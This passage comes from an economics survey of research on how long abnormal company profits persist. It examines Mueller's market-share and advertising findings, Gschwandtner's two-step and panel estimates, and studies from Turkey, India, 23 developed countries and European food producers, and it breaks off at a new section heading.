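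The ratio of sales to assets is low in industries that need a lot of capital. If raising capital were a serious barrier to entry, firms with a low ratio should have had higher long-run profits, but they did not. Mueller considered the measure crude, so this is only weak evidence against such a barrier.

Neither of two measures of risk explained why some companies had high long-run profits. Investors might demand permanently higher returns from risky companies, but the companies with high long-run profits had lower stock-market betas. Beta measures how strongly a company's shares move with the market, a risk that investors cannot avoid by owning many different shares. Mueller thought the causation probably ran from profits to risk, with investors regarding persistently profitable companies as safe. The second measure was the variability of a firm's profits, and its coefficient was negative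 in one version and insignificant in the other.

### Industry membership

To look for entry barriers, Mueller used the fraction of a firm's sales in each of 143 industries as a variable. At first, 21 industries had coefficients significant at the 5 percent level, compared with about seven expected by chance. Only nine or ten remained significant after he added initial profit, market share, concentration and advertising.

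Some of these industry effects were large. In the regression with initial profit but without market share, a company that sold only pharmaceuticals had a p* 59 percent above the average, and a company that made only steel had one 16 percent below it. But adding market share, and market share multiplied by advertising, reduced the effect of pharmaceuticals on the best-fit p* by about three-quarters and left it insignificant at the 5 percent level. Most of the drug companies' success therefore seems to have come from strong positions in particular drugs, not simply from being in the drug business.

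Mueller concluded that economists should pay more attention to barriers against imitation, such as patents, trademarks and secret know-how, than to barriers that protect whole industries. This conclusion supports the idea of mobility barriers. But Mueller defined industries more broadly when testing the effect of industry membership than when measuring market shares. A barrier that protects one narrow product would be hard to detect in a broad industry, and its effect might be mistaken for an effect of market share.

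### Advertising and patents

The effect of market share depended heavily on how much the industry advertised. These coefficients are from Mueller's final equations, which also include initial profit and the remaining industry effects.

| Variable | Simple p* | Best-fit p* |
|---|---|---|
| Market share | 0.643 (4.1) | 1.353 (6.1) |
| Industry advertising, percent of sales | 0.041 (3.8) | 0.064 (4.3) |
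| Market share × industry advertising | 1.408 (2.3) | 2.228 (2.9) |
| CR4 | −0.634 (5.5) | −0.448 (5.1) |
| CR4 squared | 0.677 (3.8) | – |

With the simple p*, 10 extra points of market share raise long-run profit by

0.1 × (0.643 + 1.408 × advertising)

This is 6 percent of the average profit rate in an industry without advertising, and 77 percent where advertising is 5 percent of sales. The best-fit estimates for the two cases are 14 and 125 percent. These figures probably exaggerate the effect for market leaders, because the equation assumes that every extra point of share adds the same amount. With 5 percent advertising, a 40-point difference in share would then add three times the average profit rate.

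Mueller treated an industry's advertising as a sign of how easily its firms can make their products seem different, and a large market share as a sign that a firm has done so. He did not conclude that a firm could become more profitable by advertising more. Two of the industry effects that remained significant are probably due to breakfast cereals and razors, both products that firms can easily make seem different.

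Patent intensity had no significant effect, either alone or multiplied by market share, but the data were poor. Mueller had patent counts only for 1966–68, often for very broad industries, and entered zero for industries without figures. Industries also differ in how readily their firms patent inventions.

### What the 1986 book changed

For the book, Mueller dropped the simple version of p*. *The persistence of market power* (Mueller, 1986) uses only the best-fit version, for 551 companies. A firm's projected profit can be far from its starting point. Amalgamated Sugar, one of the 551, earned 12 percent less than average in 1950–52, but its projected long-run profit was 53 percent above average. Its average market share in 1950 was only 2.4 percent, so a large share was not necessary for high profits.

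The most important change concerns patents. Mueller (1986), in *Profitability and the firm's own advertising, patent activity, risk, and other characteristics*, reports that industry advertising and industry patenting both raise profits, but only in combination with market share. In the 1983 equations, a firm with almost no market share gained from heavy advertising in its industry, but in the book it gains nothing. A firm with a large share benefits from both advertising and patenting in its industry.

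Besides the industry averages, Mueller tested each company's own advertising and patents. In *The threads gathered and conclusions woven*, Mueller (1986) concludes that neither had a significant effect on long-run profits. This fits his view that the industry figures measure an opportunity. If spending by itself created the protection, the firms that spent more should have earned more. He left beta out of the final model, again because he thought high profits caused low risk.

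### Market power or efficiency

A large market share may result from the same advantage that makes a firm profitable. A company with lower costs than its rivals can charge less, sell more and still earn more on each sale. Mueller accepted this point, which is close to Demsetz's argument about large firms. He described the relationship between share and profit as a condition that holds when a firm maximises its profits, and said that market share does not itself cause the profits.

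Mueller did find evidence against one form of the efficiency argument, which holds that large firms have lower costs only because of their size, and that any firm that grew as large would have them too. Such economies of scale should produce concentrated industries in which the biggest firms are especially profitable, giving the product of market share and concentration a strong positive coefficient. The coefficient was −0.007 in one version and −0.020 in the other, and neither was significant. Large firms in unconcentrated industries had the highest long-run profits. Particular firms could still have cost advantages that others cannot copy.

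The results for advertising suggest that at least some firms owed their large shares to distinctive products rather than low costs. Mueller thought there was more evidence for this explanation, but said that separating the two explanations would require data on each firm's prices and quantities. Peltzman (1977), by contrast, estimated that the usual link between concentration and profits comes more from lower costs than from higher prices. Salinger (1990) argued that testing market share against concentration, as much of this literature did, cannot settle which interpretation is right.

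The two explanations make similar predictions for a firm that already has a large share, since its profits last as long as rivals cannot copy whatever produced them. They differ for a firm that tries to gain share. A firm that gains share by cutting prices or buying competitors may do so without the lower costs or better product that made other large firms profitable, and Mueller's coefficient would then overstate what it gains.

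## Later studies that estimate persistence first and explain it second

Mueller's regressions explained the level at which profits settle, but not how fast they reach it. Most economists who followed him studied both. They fitted the autoregressive equation to estimate λ and p* for each firm, then looked for characteristics associated with high values. Their evidence on λ was much weaker than Mueller's evidence on p*, partly because of this two-step procedure.

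### The two-step procedure

The first step fits the standard equation to each firm's profits separately, which gives one λ and one p* per firm. The second step treats these estimates as data and relates them to the firms' characteristics:

estimated λ(i) = a + b · characteristic(i) + error

Here b is the difference in λ associated with one more unit of the characteristic. The equation for p* has the same form. Since each firm has only one λ, each characteristic must also be a single number for each firm, usually the firm's average over the period.

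An estimated λ can be far from the true value. With T years of profits, the estimate's standard error is roughly √((1 − λ²)/T). For a λ of 0.2, this is 0.22 with 20 years of data and 0.14 with 50, so with 20 years the typical error is as large as λ.

Weighting keeps badly measured firms from having too much influence. The second step divides each firm's error by the standard error of its λ, then chooses a and b to minimize the sum of squares. A firm with a standard error of 0.1 therefore counts nine times as much as one with 0.3. That ratio is too large if the true λs also vary for reasons that the characteristics don't capture, because even a perfectly measured λ would then differ from the value the characteristics predict. If that extra variation has a standard deviation of 0.2, the first firm should count only 2.6 times as much as the second.

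Averaging the characteristics also discards information. A firm whose market share rose from 10 to 30 percent looks the same as one that always had 20 percent, so the second step can't show whether the first firm's profits became more persistent as it grew. In a simulation by Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner, the two-step procedure was far less precise than a single regression when characteristics changed over time.

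### What the American equations explain

Gschwandtner applied the procedure to large US manufacturers in four overlapping periods, with a separate sample for each so that companies founded after 1950 could enter the later ones. *Profit Persistence in the "Very" Long Run* (Gschwandtner 2004; journal version 2005) instead followed companies for up to fifty years and compared survivors with non-survivors.

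In both studies, she reports weighting the second step by the inverse of the standard error. The averages she published for the fifty-year study suggest that she divided only the dependent variable by the standard error. An ordinary regression with a constant passes through the averages of its variables, so entering the average of every characteristic should give the average of whatever dependent variable she used. The table shows this calculation for her four equations with firm characteristics.

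| Equation | Result at the averages | Average estimate | Average t-value of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ, survivors | 2.77 | 0.34 | 2.78 |
| λ, companies that left | 1.44 | 0.23 | 1.44 |
| p*, survivors | 1.01 | 0.11 | 1.01 |
| p*, companies that left | −1.56 | −0.17 | −1.56 |

The results almost exactly match the t-values for λ and are far from the estimates of λ. The equations therefore explain how many standard errors λ is from zero, not λ itself. The four-period study seems to have the same problem, since its equation for 1960–80 gives 1.7 for the average firm, an impossible value for λ in its samples.

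The signs can still be informative. If all firms have the same number of years of data, a higher λ normally means a higher t-value, and with 20 years one unit of t corresponds to about 0.2 of λ. But firms with longer records get higher t-values at the same λ. Volatile profits also enlarge the standard error of p*, which pulls its t-value towards zero.

### Four periods, 1950 to 1999

The table shows the equations for λ that include both firm and industry characteristics, with the absolute value of each t-statistic in parentheses. Adjusted R² is the share of variance that the equation explains, after a penalty for the number of variables.

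| | 1950–72 | 1960–80 | 1970–90 | 1980–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms in the sample | 88 | 137 | 101 | 92 |
| Mean λ | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Firms with λ significantly different from 0 | 37.5% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 9.8% |
| Concentration (CR4) | −0.03 (1.3) | −0.02 (1.6) | 0.00 (0.1) | 0.03 (1.5) |
| Growth in number of firms in the industry | −0.06 (0.1) | 0.66 (1.6) | 0.11 (0.7) | −1.66 (1.9) |
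| Market share | −0.53 (0.7) | 0.11 (0.2) | 0.46 (1.1) | 0.55 (0.8) |
| Firm size (log of assets) | 0.34 (2.0) | 0.08 (0.6) | −0.01 (0.1) | −0.18 (1.5) |
| Growth of the firm's sales | 0.78 (0.3) | 6.87 (3.1) | −0.06 (0.2) | 0.01 (1.0) |
| Adjusted R² | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

Gschwandtner attributes the fall in mean λ to foreign competition. Imports relative to GDP were on average three times as high in 1971–2000 as in 1950–70. But profits also became about five times as volatile between the first period and the last, and her profit measure includes special items such as write-offs. One-off gains and losses lower the estimated λ even when competition has not changed. If they make up half the variance of a firm's profits and the other half has a λ of 0.5, the estimated λ is 0.25.

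Even with a low λ, profits did not converge to a common level. In 1980–99, the third of firms with the highest initial profits started on average 106 percent above the norm and had a p* 70 percent above it. The lowest third started 165 percent below the norm and had a p* 84 percent below it. For each period, she rejected the hypothesis that all firms share the same p*.

Larger companies had more persistent profits in 1950–72. By the conversion above, a company with twice the assets of another would have a λ about 0.05 higher. In 1960–80, companies whose annual sales growth was 10 percentage points higher had a λ about 0.15 higher. Gschwandtner suggests that firms in growing markets feel less pressure to cut prices. Growing firms also had a higher p* in that period. No characteristic was significant in 1970–90.

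These findings are fragile. Each equation has eight characteristics, three of which the table omits, so the four periods give 32 tests on λ. Two of the 32 are significant at the 5 percent level, and one or two would be expected even if no characteristic mattered. The result for size is no stronger than chance would produce. The result for sales growth is stronger, but it disappears in the periods before and after 1960–80, even though each overlaps with those years by about a decade.

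Market share has no significant effect in any period, but this is weak evidence about real market shares because the measure has the same flaw as in her work with Crespo Cuaresma. The measured share averaged 82 percent in 1980–99.

### The equation that explains nine-tenths of everything

For 1980–99, Gschwandtner also had data on advertising, R&D, exports, imports and mergers. Adding them made nearly every characteristic significant and raised the share of variance explained to about 0.9 for both λ and p*. Concentration, market share, size and mergers had positive coefficients in the equation for λ, while advertising, R&D and exports had negative ones. She concluded that a concentrated industry and intense merger activity had become essential for high and persistent profits.

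The equation for λ is hard to believe once it is set beside smaller versions of itself.

| Characteristic | Industry characteristics only | Firm characteristics only | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | 0.3 (2.5) | – | 0.2 (18.4) |
| Advertising in the industry | 1.1 (1.5) | – | −1.2 (4.6) |
| R&D in the industry | −0.0 (0.6) | – | −0.01 (15.5) |
| Exports of the industry | 0.0 (0.5) | – | −0.01 (6.8) |
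| Market share | – | 0.6 (1.2) | 1.5 (4.1) |
| Firm size (log of assets) | – | 0.1 (1.0) | 0.6 (10.6) |
| Spending on mergers, relative to assets | – | 0.01 (0.0) | 0.04 (5.9) |
| Adjusted R² | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The industry characteristics and the firm characteristics each explain a tenth of the variance on their own, so together they would normally explain about a fifth. They can explain more if the two sets are closely related and their effects partly cancel, but an increase to nine-tenths would be extraordinary. The coefficient on advertising also changes from positive to negative. The coefficient on firm size changes from −0.18 in the earlier equation for the same period to +0.6 here.

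A second check uses the noise in the estimates of λ. Even if every firm had a true λ of zero, estimation error would give the t-values a standard deviation of about 1 across firms. Characteristics can explain this noise only by chance. If they really explained 90 percent of the variance in the t-values, noise could make up at most the other 10 percent, so the standard deviation would have to be above 3. About half the firms would then have a λ significantly different from zero, but only 9 of the 92 firms in the full sample did.

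Gschwandtner does not report how many firms the twelve-variable equation uses. The number may be small, because a firm needs data on every characteristic to be included. If random numbers replaced the twelve characteristics, the adjusted R² would reach 0.9 nearly one time in four with 14 firms, but less than one time in a thousand with 20. Chance alone is therefore a plausible explanation for so high a value only if the sample is tiny, though a few extreme firms could produce one in a somewhat larger sample. The very high t-values also suggest a small sample, because her type of standard error tends to be too small when an equation has almost as many variables as firms.

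The coefficients are therefore poor evidence of what slows convergence. The same limit on explainable variance also casts doubt on the finding that industry membership explained 1 percent of the variation in λ in 1950–72 and more than 50 percent in 1980–99.

Few other studies include mergers and exports. Mergers had a measurable relationship with λ only after the industry characteristics were added to the equation. For p*, the coefficient on merger spending was 0.2 (t = 1.4) with firm characteristics alone and 0.3 (t = 6.2) in the full equation. Gschwandtner thinks the sample may contain companies that were good at buying young, profitable businesses. Profitable companies can also afford more acquisitions, which would produce the same pattern. Mueller had found that mergers pull profit rates towards the average.

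Exports could lower persistence because exporters face competitors from many countries, while domestic firms may face only a few. Foreign demand also adds fluctuations to exporters' profits. The coefficients on exports are negative in the full equations for both λ and p*, but the data measure exports for the whole industry, not for each firm.

The published version of the study, *Evolution of Profit Persistence in the USA* (Gschwandtner, 2012), divides the half-century into three non-overlapping periods and finds that competition increased throughout, whereas the working paper found that it weakened slightly at the end. The summary lists firm size, industry size and industry growth as key determinants, along with risk, advertising and exports in more recent years. It no longer lists concentration, market share or mergers.

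### Companies that survived and companies that left

A sample of only surviving firms may make profits look more stable than they are. Gschwandtner therefore studied companies that were among the 500 largest US manufacturers in 1950 and separated those with complete records to 1999 from those that disappeared earlier.

| | 85 survivors | 72 companies that left |
|---|---|---|
| Mean λ | 0.34 | 0.23 |
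| Mean size of λ, ignoring its sign | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| λ significantly different from 0 | 65.9% | 36.1% |
| p* significantly above the norm | 25.9% | 12.5% |
| Top third: initial profit, relative to the norm | +47% | +45% |
| Top third: p*, relative to the norm | +35% | +9% |
| Bottom third: initial profit, relative to the norm | −30% | −37% |
| Bottom third: p*, relative to the norm | −14% | −41% |

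The most profitable companies in the two groups started at almost the same level, but those that later disappeared lost much more of their advantage. The least profitable of the companies that disappeared did not recover at all. Some successful companies disappeared too, because most exits were mergers or acquisitions.

Gschwandtner takes the lower λ of the companies that left as a sign that they faced more competition. Their shorter records could account for much of the difference. Estimates of λ from a series of T years are too low by about (1 + 3λ)/T on average. If the true λ is 0.3, the shortfall is 0.04 with the survivors' 50 years and 0.19 with ten years, the shortest record she accepted.

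Her stationarity test, which screens out firms with a λ near 1, widens the gap because a short series passes only if its estimated λ is very low. By a rough calculation for the usual form of the test, a ten-year series needs an estimated λ of around zero or below to pass, while a 50-year series can pass with an estimate of nearly 0.7. Fewer than 30 percent of the departed companies with long enough records passed, compared with about 60 percent of the survivors.

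Long records can have the opposite problem. Survivors' mean λ over fifty years is higher than the mean in any of her 20-year periods. If a company's p* changes during those fifty years, an equation with one fixed p* makes the change look like slow convergence, which may account for some of the survivors' persistence.

In the second step for survivors, λ was significantly higher only in industries where the number of firms was growing. The coefficient was 0.90 with a t-value of 2.8, and it hardly changed when she added firm characteristics. This result could depend on a handful of industries, because the growth variable has a median of 1.3 but a mean of 18. The coefficient on concentration, measured by the share of the eight largest firms, was 0.024 with a t-value of 1.7, which fell to 1.3 when she added firm characteristics. She concludes in her summary that concentration seems to play an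 important role, but these figures don't support that strong a claim.

Size was the only significant characteristic among companies that left. Larger ones had a higher λ (coefficient 0.42, t-value 2.2) and a higher p*. But record lengths vary in this group. If larger companies took longer to disappear, their longer records alone would give them higher t-values for λ. Among survivors, which all have 50 years of records, size had no significant relationship with either λ or p*.

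Gschwandtner also tested industry membership, using 61 industries for 85 survivors and 53 industries for the 72 others. At least 37 of the 61 industries contained only one survivor, so the industry's effect on λ cannot be separated from the company's in those cases. Survivors in pharmaceuticals, organic chemicals and concrete products had unusually low λs, and those in aircraft and computer peripherals had high ones. Gschwandtner attributes the low values to low sunk costs, which is an odd description of pharmaceuticals, where companies cannot recover what they spend on failed drugs.

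### Turkey and India

Yurtoglu (2004), in *Persistence of firm-level profitability in Turkey*, applied the procedure to 172 of the country's largest manufacturers. An earlier conference version with the same title (Yurtoğlu, 2000) used profits from the early 1980s to 1999. Abnormal profits disappeared moderately quickly, except at the most profitable firms. Yurtoglu concluded that competition in Turkey was no weaker than in developed countries, contrary to a common view of developing economies.

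According to Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner, Yurtoglu found that concentration was associated with a higher λ and a higher p*. Firm size had no significant effect. Faster-growing firms had a higher p*, but this result was significant only at the 10 percent level. Firms that exported more of their output had a lower p*. This is better evidence on exports than the American equation because it compares individual firms.

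Yurtoglu attributes the lasting differences in profit to firm characteristics, not industry effects, despite finding a positive coefficient on concentration. Concentration can have a reliably positive coefficient and still explain only a small part of why firms differ. Mueller also emphasized the firm in his study of American data, although he found a negative coefficient on concentration once he controlled for market share.

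Yurtoglu also found that profits persisted more at companies belonging to a business group, a set of legally separate companies under common control. Membership might help a company obtain loans or political access that outsiders lack, which would protect high profits. A group can also support a struggling member until it recovers, which could raise λ by less than it raises the profits of weak members. Groups may also acquire companies that are already doing well.

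More recent Turkish evidence supports the same conclusion. Doruk (2022), in *Neither Parasite nor Paragon*, used panel methods on manufacturers between 1990 and 2017 and found higher persistence among members of TUSIAD, the main association of large industrialists. Companies that belong to an association often belong to a business group too, but the two kinds of membership are different. Successful companies are also more likely to join the association, so the comparison does not establish that membership protects profits.

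Kambhampati (1995), in *The Persistence of Profit Differentials in Indian Industry*, studied whole industries and found that many kept above-average profits over time. Persistence was higher in fast-growing industries with high strategic barriers, which are barriers that established firms create themselves. Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner report that the coefficient on concentration was positive but significant only at the 10 percent level. Gschwandtner describes the coefficient on growth as small but highly significant, which agrees with her own result for surviving American firms.

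Growth is hard to interpret in both countries. When demand rises faster than firms can build new capacity, they can keep prices up, so their profits last longer. But persistent profits may also attract new firms and so cause growth in the number of firms. Averages over a whole period cannot separate these two explanations.

Kambhampati also found that government controls made profits less persistent. This is surprising if the controls were mainly licences, which should protect the firms that hold them by keeping out new competitors. Controls on prices or output would have the opposite effect, because they limit what established firms can earn.

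## Panel studies that let the speed of convergence vary

The two-step procedure gives each firm a single λ, so it cannot show how persistence changes over time. In *Tracing the dynamics of competition*, Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner (2005) instead let λ vary from year to year as a random process. In the published version, they find ample evidence that λ changed over time, using data on more than a hundred US firms. To explain these changes rather than only track them, they built another model in which λ depends on the characteristics of the firm and its industry.

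### The interaction model

The starting point is the standard equation, but α and λ can now differ between firms and change each year:

profit(t) = α(t) + λ(t) · profit(t−1) + error

α(t) = α₀ + α₁ · x(t)

λ(t) = λ₀ + λ₁ · z(t)

Here x and z are characteristics such as concentration or market share, and the same characteristic can appear in both places. Substituting the last two lines into the first gives an equation that a single regression can estimate:

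profit(t) = α₀ + α₁ · x(t) + λ₀ · profit(t−1) + λ₁ · z(t) · profit(t−1) + error

The model is named for its interaction term, the product of z and last year's profit. The term's coefficient, λ₁, is how much λ rises when z rises by one unit. If λ₀ is 0.3, λ₁ is 0.5 and z is market share, a firm with a 20 percent share has a λ of 0.4. If its share grows to 60 percent, its λ rises to 0.6.

The long-run rate also depends on the characteristics:

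p* = (α₀ + α₁ · x) / (1 − λ₀ − λ₁ · z)

A characteristic can therefore change p* in two ways. If it raises α, p* rises for every firm. If it raises only λ, p* moves further from zero, whether it is positive or negative. For example, raising λ from 0.4 to 0.6 increases p* from 3.3 to 5 points for a firm with an α of 2, but lowers it from −3.3 to −5 points for a firm with an α of −2.

### How much precision the single regression gains

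Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner compared the two methods on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They generated profits from

profit(t) = 0.5 + (0.5 + 0.5 · z) · profit(t−1) + error

and drew z at random between 0 and 1. The true λ₁ is therefore 0.5. Each experiment had 100 firms with 50 years of profits, and they repeated it 1,000 times. In one version, each firm kept the same z throughout. In the other, it drew a new z every year.

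| Estimates of λ₁ | Single regression, z fixed | Two-step, z fixed | Single regression, z changes | Two-step, z changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.500 | 0.506 | 0.500 | 0.491 |
| Lowest | 0.491 | 0.473 | 0.495 | −0.122 |
| Highest | 0.508 | 0.533 | 0.504 | 1.225 |
| Standard deviation | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.214 |

Both methods are about right on average. But when z changes from year to year, the two-step estimates have more than 200 times the standard deviation of the direct ones. A researcher using the two-step method on one data set could get an estimate anywhere from slightly negative to more than double the true value.

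Any gain in practice should be much smaller than the factor of 200. Here z is a new random number every year, so its fifty-year average is close to 0.5 for every firm, and the second step has almost no variation between firms to use. Real characteristics change slowly, and firms differ in them for decades, so the version with a fixed z is more realistic. In that version, the two-step estimates have only three times the standard deviation.

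The artificial firms also all have the same α. A firm with a fixed z of 0 settles at a profit of 1 and a firm with a z of 0.5 settles at 2, while the yearly shocks are small by comparison. The single regression can therefore estimate λ largely from differences in average profit, with little information about how fast shocks fade. Real firms also differ in α, and a regression that ignores this will make a permanently profitable firm look like a slowly converging one.

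### Results for 156 American companies

The real data cover 156 companies that were among the 500 largest US manufacturers in 1950 and had complete profit records to 1999. The industry figures come from a government census taken every five years, so Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner estimated the years in between by linear interpolation. They then removed variables from the regression until only significant ones remained.

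The table gives their estimates from the version with both industry and firm characteristics, which uses 7,382 yearly observations. The last two columns apply the coefficients to a firm with average characteristics, whose λ is about 0.63. Changes in p* are percentages of the average profit rate.

| Characteristic | Effect on λ per unit (standard error) | Size of change | Change in λ | Change in p* |
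|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration (CR4, in points) | 0.005 (0.0004) | +10 points | +0.05 | about 0 |
| Value of industry shipments ($ trillion) | −1.7 (0.33) | +$10 billion | −0.017 | about 0 |
| Number of firms in the industry (hundreds) | −0.001 (below 0.0005) | +1,000 firms | −0.01 | about 0 |
| Market share (from 0 to 1) | 0.121 (0.024) | +10 percentage points | +0.012 | −2% |
| Growth of the firm's sales | −0.123 (0.037) | +10 percentage points | −0.012 | +16% |
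| Volatility of the firm's profit rate | −0.032 (0.008) | +0.5 | −0.016 | −12% |
| Firm size (log of assets) | Not significant | Twice the assets | none | +2% |

Concentration has the largest effect on speed. A 40-point increase in CR4, about two standard deviations, raises λ by 0.2. If λ rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the half-life lengthens from 0.8 to 1.4 years. The same increase lengthens the half-life more for firms that already converge slowly. Around the average λ of 0.63, moving from 20 points below average concentration to 20 points above doubles the half-life, from 1.1 to 2.2 years.

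Profits also persist less in larger industries, whether size is measured by shipments or by the number of firms. Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner see the two findings as support for the traditional argument, which they trace to the economist Edward Chamberlin, that a few large firms avoid price competition.

They also conclude that concentration raises long-run profits, because it raises λ and has no significant effect on α. This holds only for firms with a positive α. If α is negative, a higher λ makes profits settle further below the norm. The average firm in the sample has an α close to zero, so concentration hardly changes its p*. The estimates therefore suggest that concentration prolongs profits both above and below the norm, although the model cannot test this because it uses the same λ for both.

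### Slow convergence or lasting differences

The version with industry characteristics does not give each firm its own intercept, which may bias the result for concentration. Suppose that firms have the same true λ but settle permanently at different levels, and that these lasting differences make up a share s of the total variance in profits. A regression with one intercept for all firms then estimates, in a large sample,

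estimated λ = λ + (1 − λ) · s

If the true λ is 0.4 in every industry, but lasting differences make up a third of the variance in concentrated industries and none of it in unconcentrated ones, the estimated λ is 0.6 in concentrated industries and 0.4 in unconcentrated ones. This gap of 0.2 equals the effect of a 40-point difference in CR4, even though profits converge equally fast in both groups.

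The data show signs of this bias. In a simple regression of profit on last year's profit, λ is 0.667, close to the 0.62 implied by the Fama and French work that Gschwandtner and Hauser cite. Giving each firm its own intercept lowers λ to 0.538. By the formula, lasting differences would then make up a little over a quarter of the variance.

The two-step procedure avoids this problem because it estimates a separate intercept for each firm. Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner ran it on the same companies and found a coefficient of 0.003 on concentration, with a standard error of 0.001. By this estimate, a 40-point increase in CR4 raises λ by 0.12 and lengthens the half-life from 0.8 to 1.1 years. The effect of concentration is still positive, but it is smaller and much less precise than in the single regression. The lower precision is probably realistic, because the single regression's thousands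 of observations come from only 156 firms, and the concentration figures between census years add no new information.

The characteristics also explain little additional variance in profits. Last year's profit alone explains 44 percent, and adding all the characteristics raises this to 47 percent. A version with a separate intercept and λ for each industry, plus firm characteristics, reaches 50 percent. Last year's profit accounts for most of that 50 percent, although Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner write that industry effects explain almost half of the variation in profits.

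### Growth, risk and size

The two methods give opposite results for sales growth. In the single regression, faster growth lowers λ, whereas in the two-step regression an extra 10 percentage points of yearly growth raise it by 0.14. The two-step estimate is close to what Gschwandtner found for 1960–80. A lower λ means faster adjustment, so Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner misinterpret their negative coefficient when they take it to mean that fast-growing firms adjust slowly.

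The results may differ because the methods compare different things. The two-step procedure compares firms that grew quickly over the whole half-century with firms that grew slowly. The single regression also compares good and bad years within the same firm. When sales jump, something new has probably happened to the business, so last year's profit should be a worse guide to this year's. This would lower λ, but the drop would be weak evidence about competition. The within-firm comparison also makes the large effect of growth on p* doubtful, since strong demand in a given year raises both sales and profits.

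More volatile profits are associated with a lower λ and a lower p*. The result for p* agrees with Mueller's evidence against the idea that high profits compensate for high risk. The effect on λ may be partly mechanical, because one-off items in the accounts raise volatility and lower the estimated λ. In the two-step regression, volatility has no significant effect on λ.

Larger firms settle at slightly higher profits. Size affects λ only in the version with industry effects, where a firm with twice the assets has a λ about 0.016 lower, a difference too small to matter much.

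### What the market share result means

Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner say in the summaries of both their working paper and the 2013 journal version that market share has a surprisingly negative impact on profit persistence. But the estimates in the working paper show a positive effect on λ, both with industry effects (0.184) and without them (0.121), which means that firms with a larger measured share converge more slowly. Only the effect on long-run profit is negative, which means that these firms converge to a lower level.

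For example, an otherwise average firm with a measured share of 20 percent has a λ of 0.58, which gives a half-life of 1.3 years, and its profit rate settles about 9 percent above the average. With a measured share of 80 percent, the firm has a λ of 0.65 and a half-life of 1.6 years, and its profit rate settles about 2 percent below the average.

This probably has little to do with market share, because the measure divides a company's sales in all industries by the total sales of only one. That is probably why the average share is an implausible 62 percent. If a company sells $3 billion of tyres and $7 billion of other goods, and the tyre industry sells $12 billion, its true share of the tyre market is 25 percent but its measured share is 83 percent. Foreign sales can also inflate the figure, because company accounts include them but the US census does not count production abroad.

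Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner mention a further problem in a footnote. A firm's share may be too high if the sample contains only a few firms from its industry. This would happen if they calculated an industry's sales by adding up the sales of the firms in their sample. A firm that is the only one from its industry would then have a share of 100 percent, however small it is. With 156 firms spread over many industries, there could be many such cases.

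Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner attribute both the positive effect on λ and the negative effect on p* to diversification. A diversified company's profits may take longer to settle because they depend on adjustment in several industries, and most studies find that diversified companies are less profitable. The negative effect on p* therefore does not contradict the positive effect Mueller found using product-by-product market shares. The positive effect on λ is uncertain, since the two-step estimate for the same firms is 0.057 with a standard error of 0.052.

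### Size and market share in 23 countries

A later study with far more firms also links market share to slow convergence. *Sustainable Competitive Advantage and Profitability Persistence* (Maury, 2017) covers companies from 23 developed countries between 1985 and 2013. Maury used characteristics such as size and market share to build an index of economic rents, which are returns above what a firm needs to stay in business. Profits moved back towards the mean significantly more slowly in firms that scored high on the index. Traditional measures of entry barriers did not predict slower convergence.

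The index combines size with market share, so its effect could come from either. Maury also found slower reversion in firms that had kept their market share over time and in firms with a better long-term record of profitability. He calls such characteristics outcomes of a competitive advantage, and found that outcomes predicted persistence better than the sources of the advantage did.

This makes sense if the sources are hard to measure. Spending data, for instance, show what a firm paid for a brand or a factory but not whether that brand or factory kept rivals out. A market share that has lasted for years is better evidence that something kept them out, even if nobody can identify what. Similarly, Mueller found that market share predicted long-run profits but a firm's own advertising and patents did not.

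Past profitability is a less informative predictor. A firm that has earned high profits for a long time probably has a high long-run profit rate (p*). If a study measures reversion to an average shared by all firms, such a firm will seem to converge slowly even if it returns quickly to its own p*. Maury's result is therefore more useful for predicting which profits will last than for explaining why they last.

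Entry barriers may still slow convergence despite Maury's finding. Goddard and colleagues found that bank profits were more persistent in countries with higher entry barriers, and a licence requirement that keeps new banks out is a more direct obstacle than most barriers measured from company accounts.

### European food companies

Studies of large listed companies cannot show whether size matters over its full range. Gschwandtner and Hirsch studied food producers of almost any size in five European countries between 1996 and 2008. They used the two-step procedure, with up to four earlier years of profits in the first step. The study later appeared in a journal as Hirsch and Gschwandtner (2013), *Profit Persistence in the European Food Industry*.

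The table shows their estimates. As in Gschwandtner's earlier work, they divided each λ by its standard error, so the coefficients on size are measured in standard errors of λ.

| Country | Firms | Mean λ | Effect of firm size (log of assets) on λ, with t-value | Market share of the five largest supermarket chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 679 | 0.06 | 0.088 (2.0) | 77% |
| France | 2,394 | 0.19 | 0.152 (5.3) | 69% |
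| Italy | 548 | 0.14 | −0.025 (0.4) | 41% |
| Spain | 867 | 0.20 | 0.122 (2.6) | 79% |
| United Kingdom | 188 | 0.23 | 0.352 (2.4) | 54% |

Larger firms have more persistent profits in every country except Italy, although the result for Belgium is significant only at the 10 percent level. With 13 years of data, the standard error of λ is about 0.27. A French firm with ten times the assets of another would therefore have a λ about 0.09 higher. In Britain the difference would be about 0.22, but the characteristics are not jointly significant there.

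Gschwandtner and Hirsch attribute this to advantages of scale in costs, regulation and bargaining. Accounting errors and one-off items could also explain it, because a single bad debt or repair bill can dominate a year's profit at a company with twenty employees and so lower its estimated λ.

Concentration among food producers had a positive effect only in France, where it was significant at the 10 percent level. Market share had a significant effect on λ only in Italy, and the coefficient there was almost zero. Gschwandtner and Hirsch warn that their measure of market share, too, may reflect diversification. Firms whose assets grew faster had more persistent profits in Belgium, France and Spain, but less persistent profits in Britain. All the characteristics together explain only 1 to 3 percent of the variation in λ between firms.

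The low average λs suggest stronger competition than in manufacturing as a whole, where most earlier studies found averages above 0.4. Gschwandtner and Hirsch attribute this to saturated markets and powerful supermarket chains. Belgium and Britain fit the explanation, but Spain has the most concentrated supermarkets and the second-highest λ, while Italy has the least concentrated and the second-lowest. Part of the gap also arises because short data series bias λ downward. By the approximation for this bias, a reported λ of 0.19 from 13 years of data corresponds to a true value of about 0.34.

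### Does firm size slow convergence?

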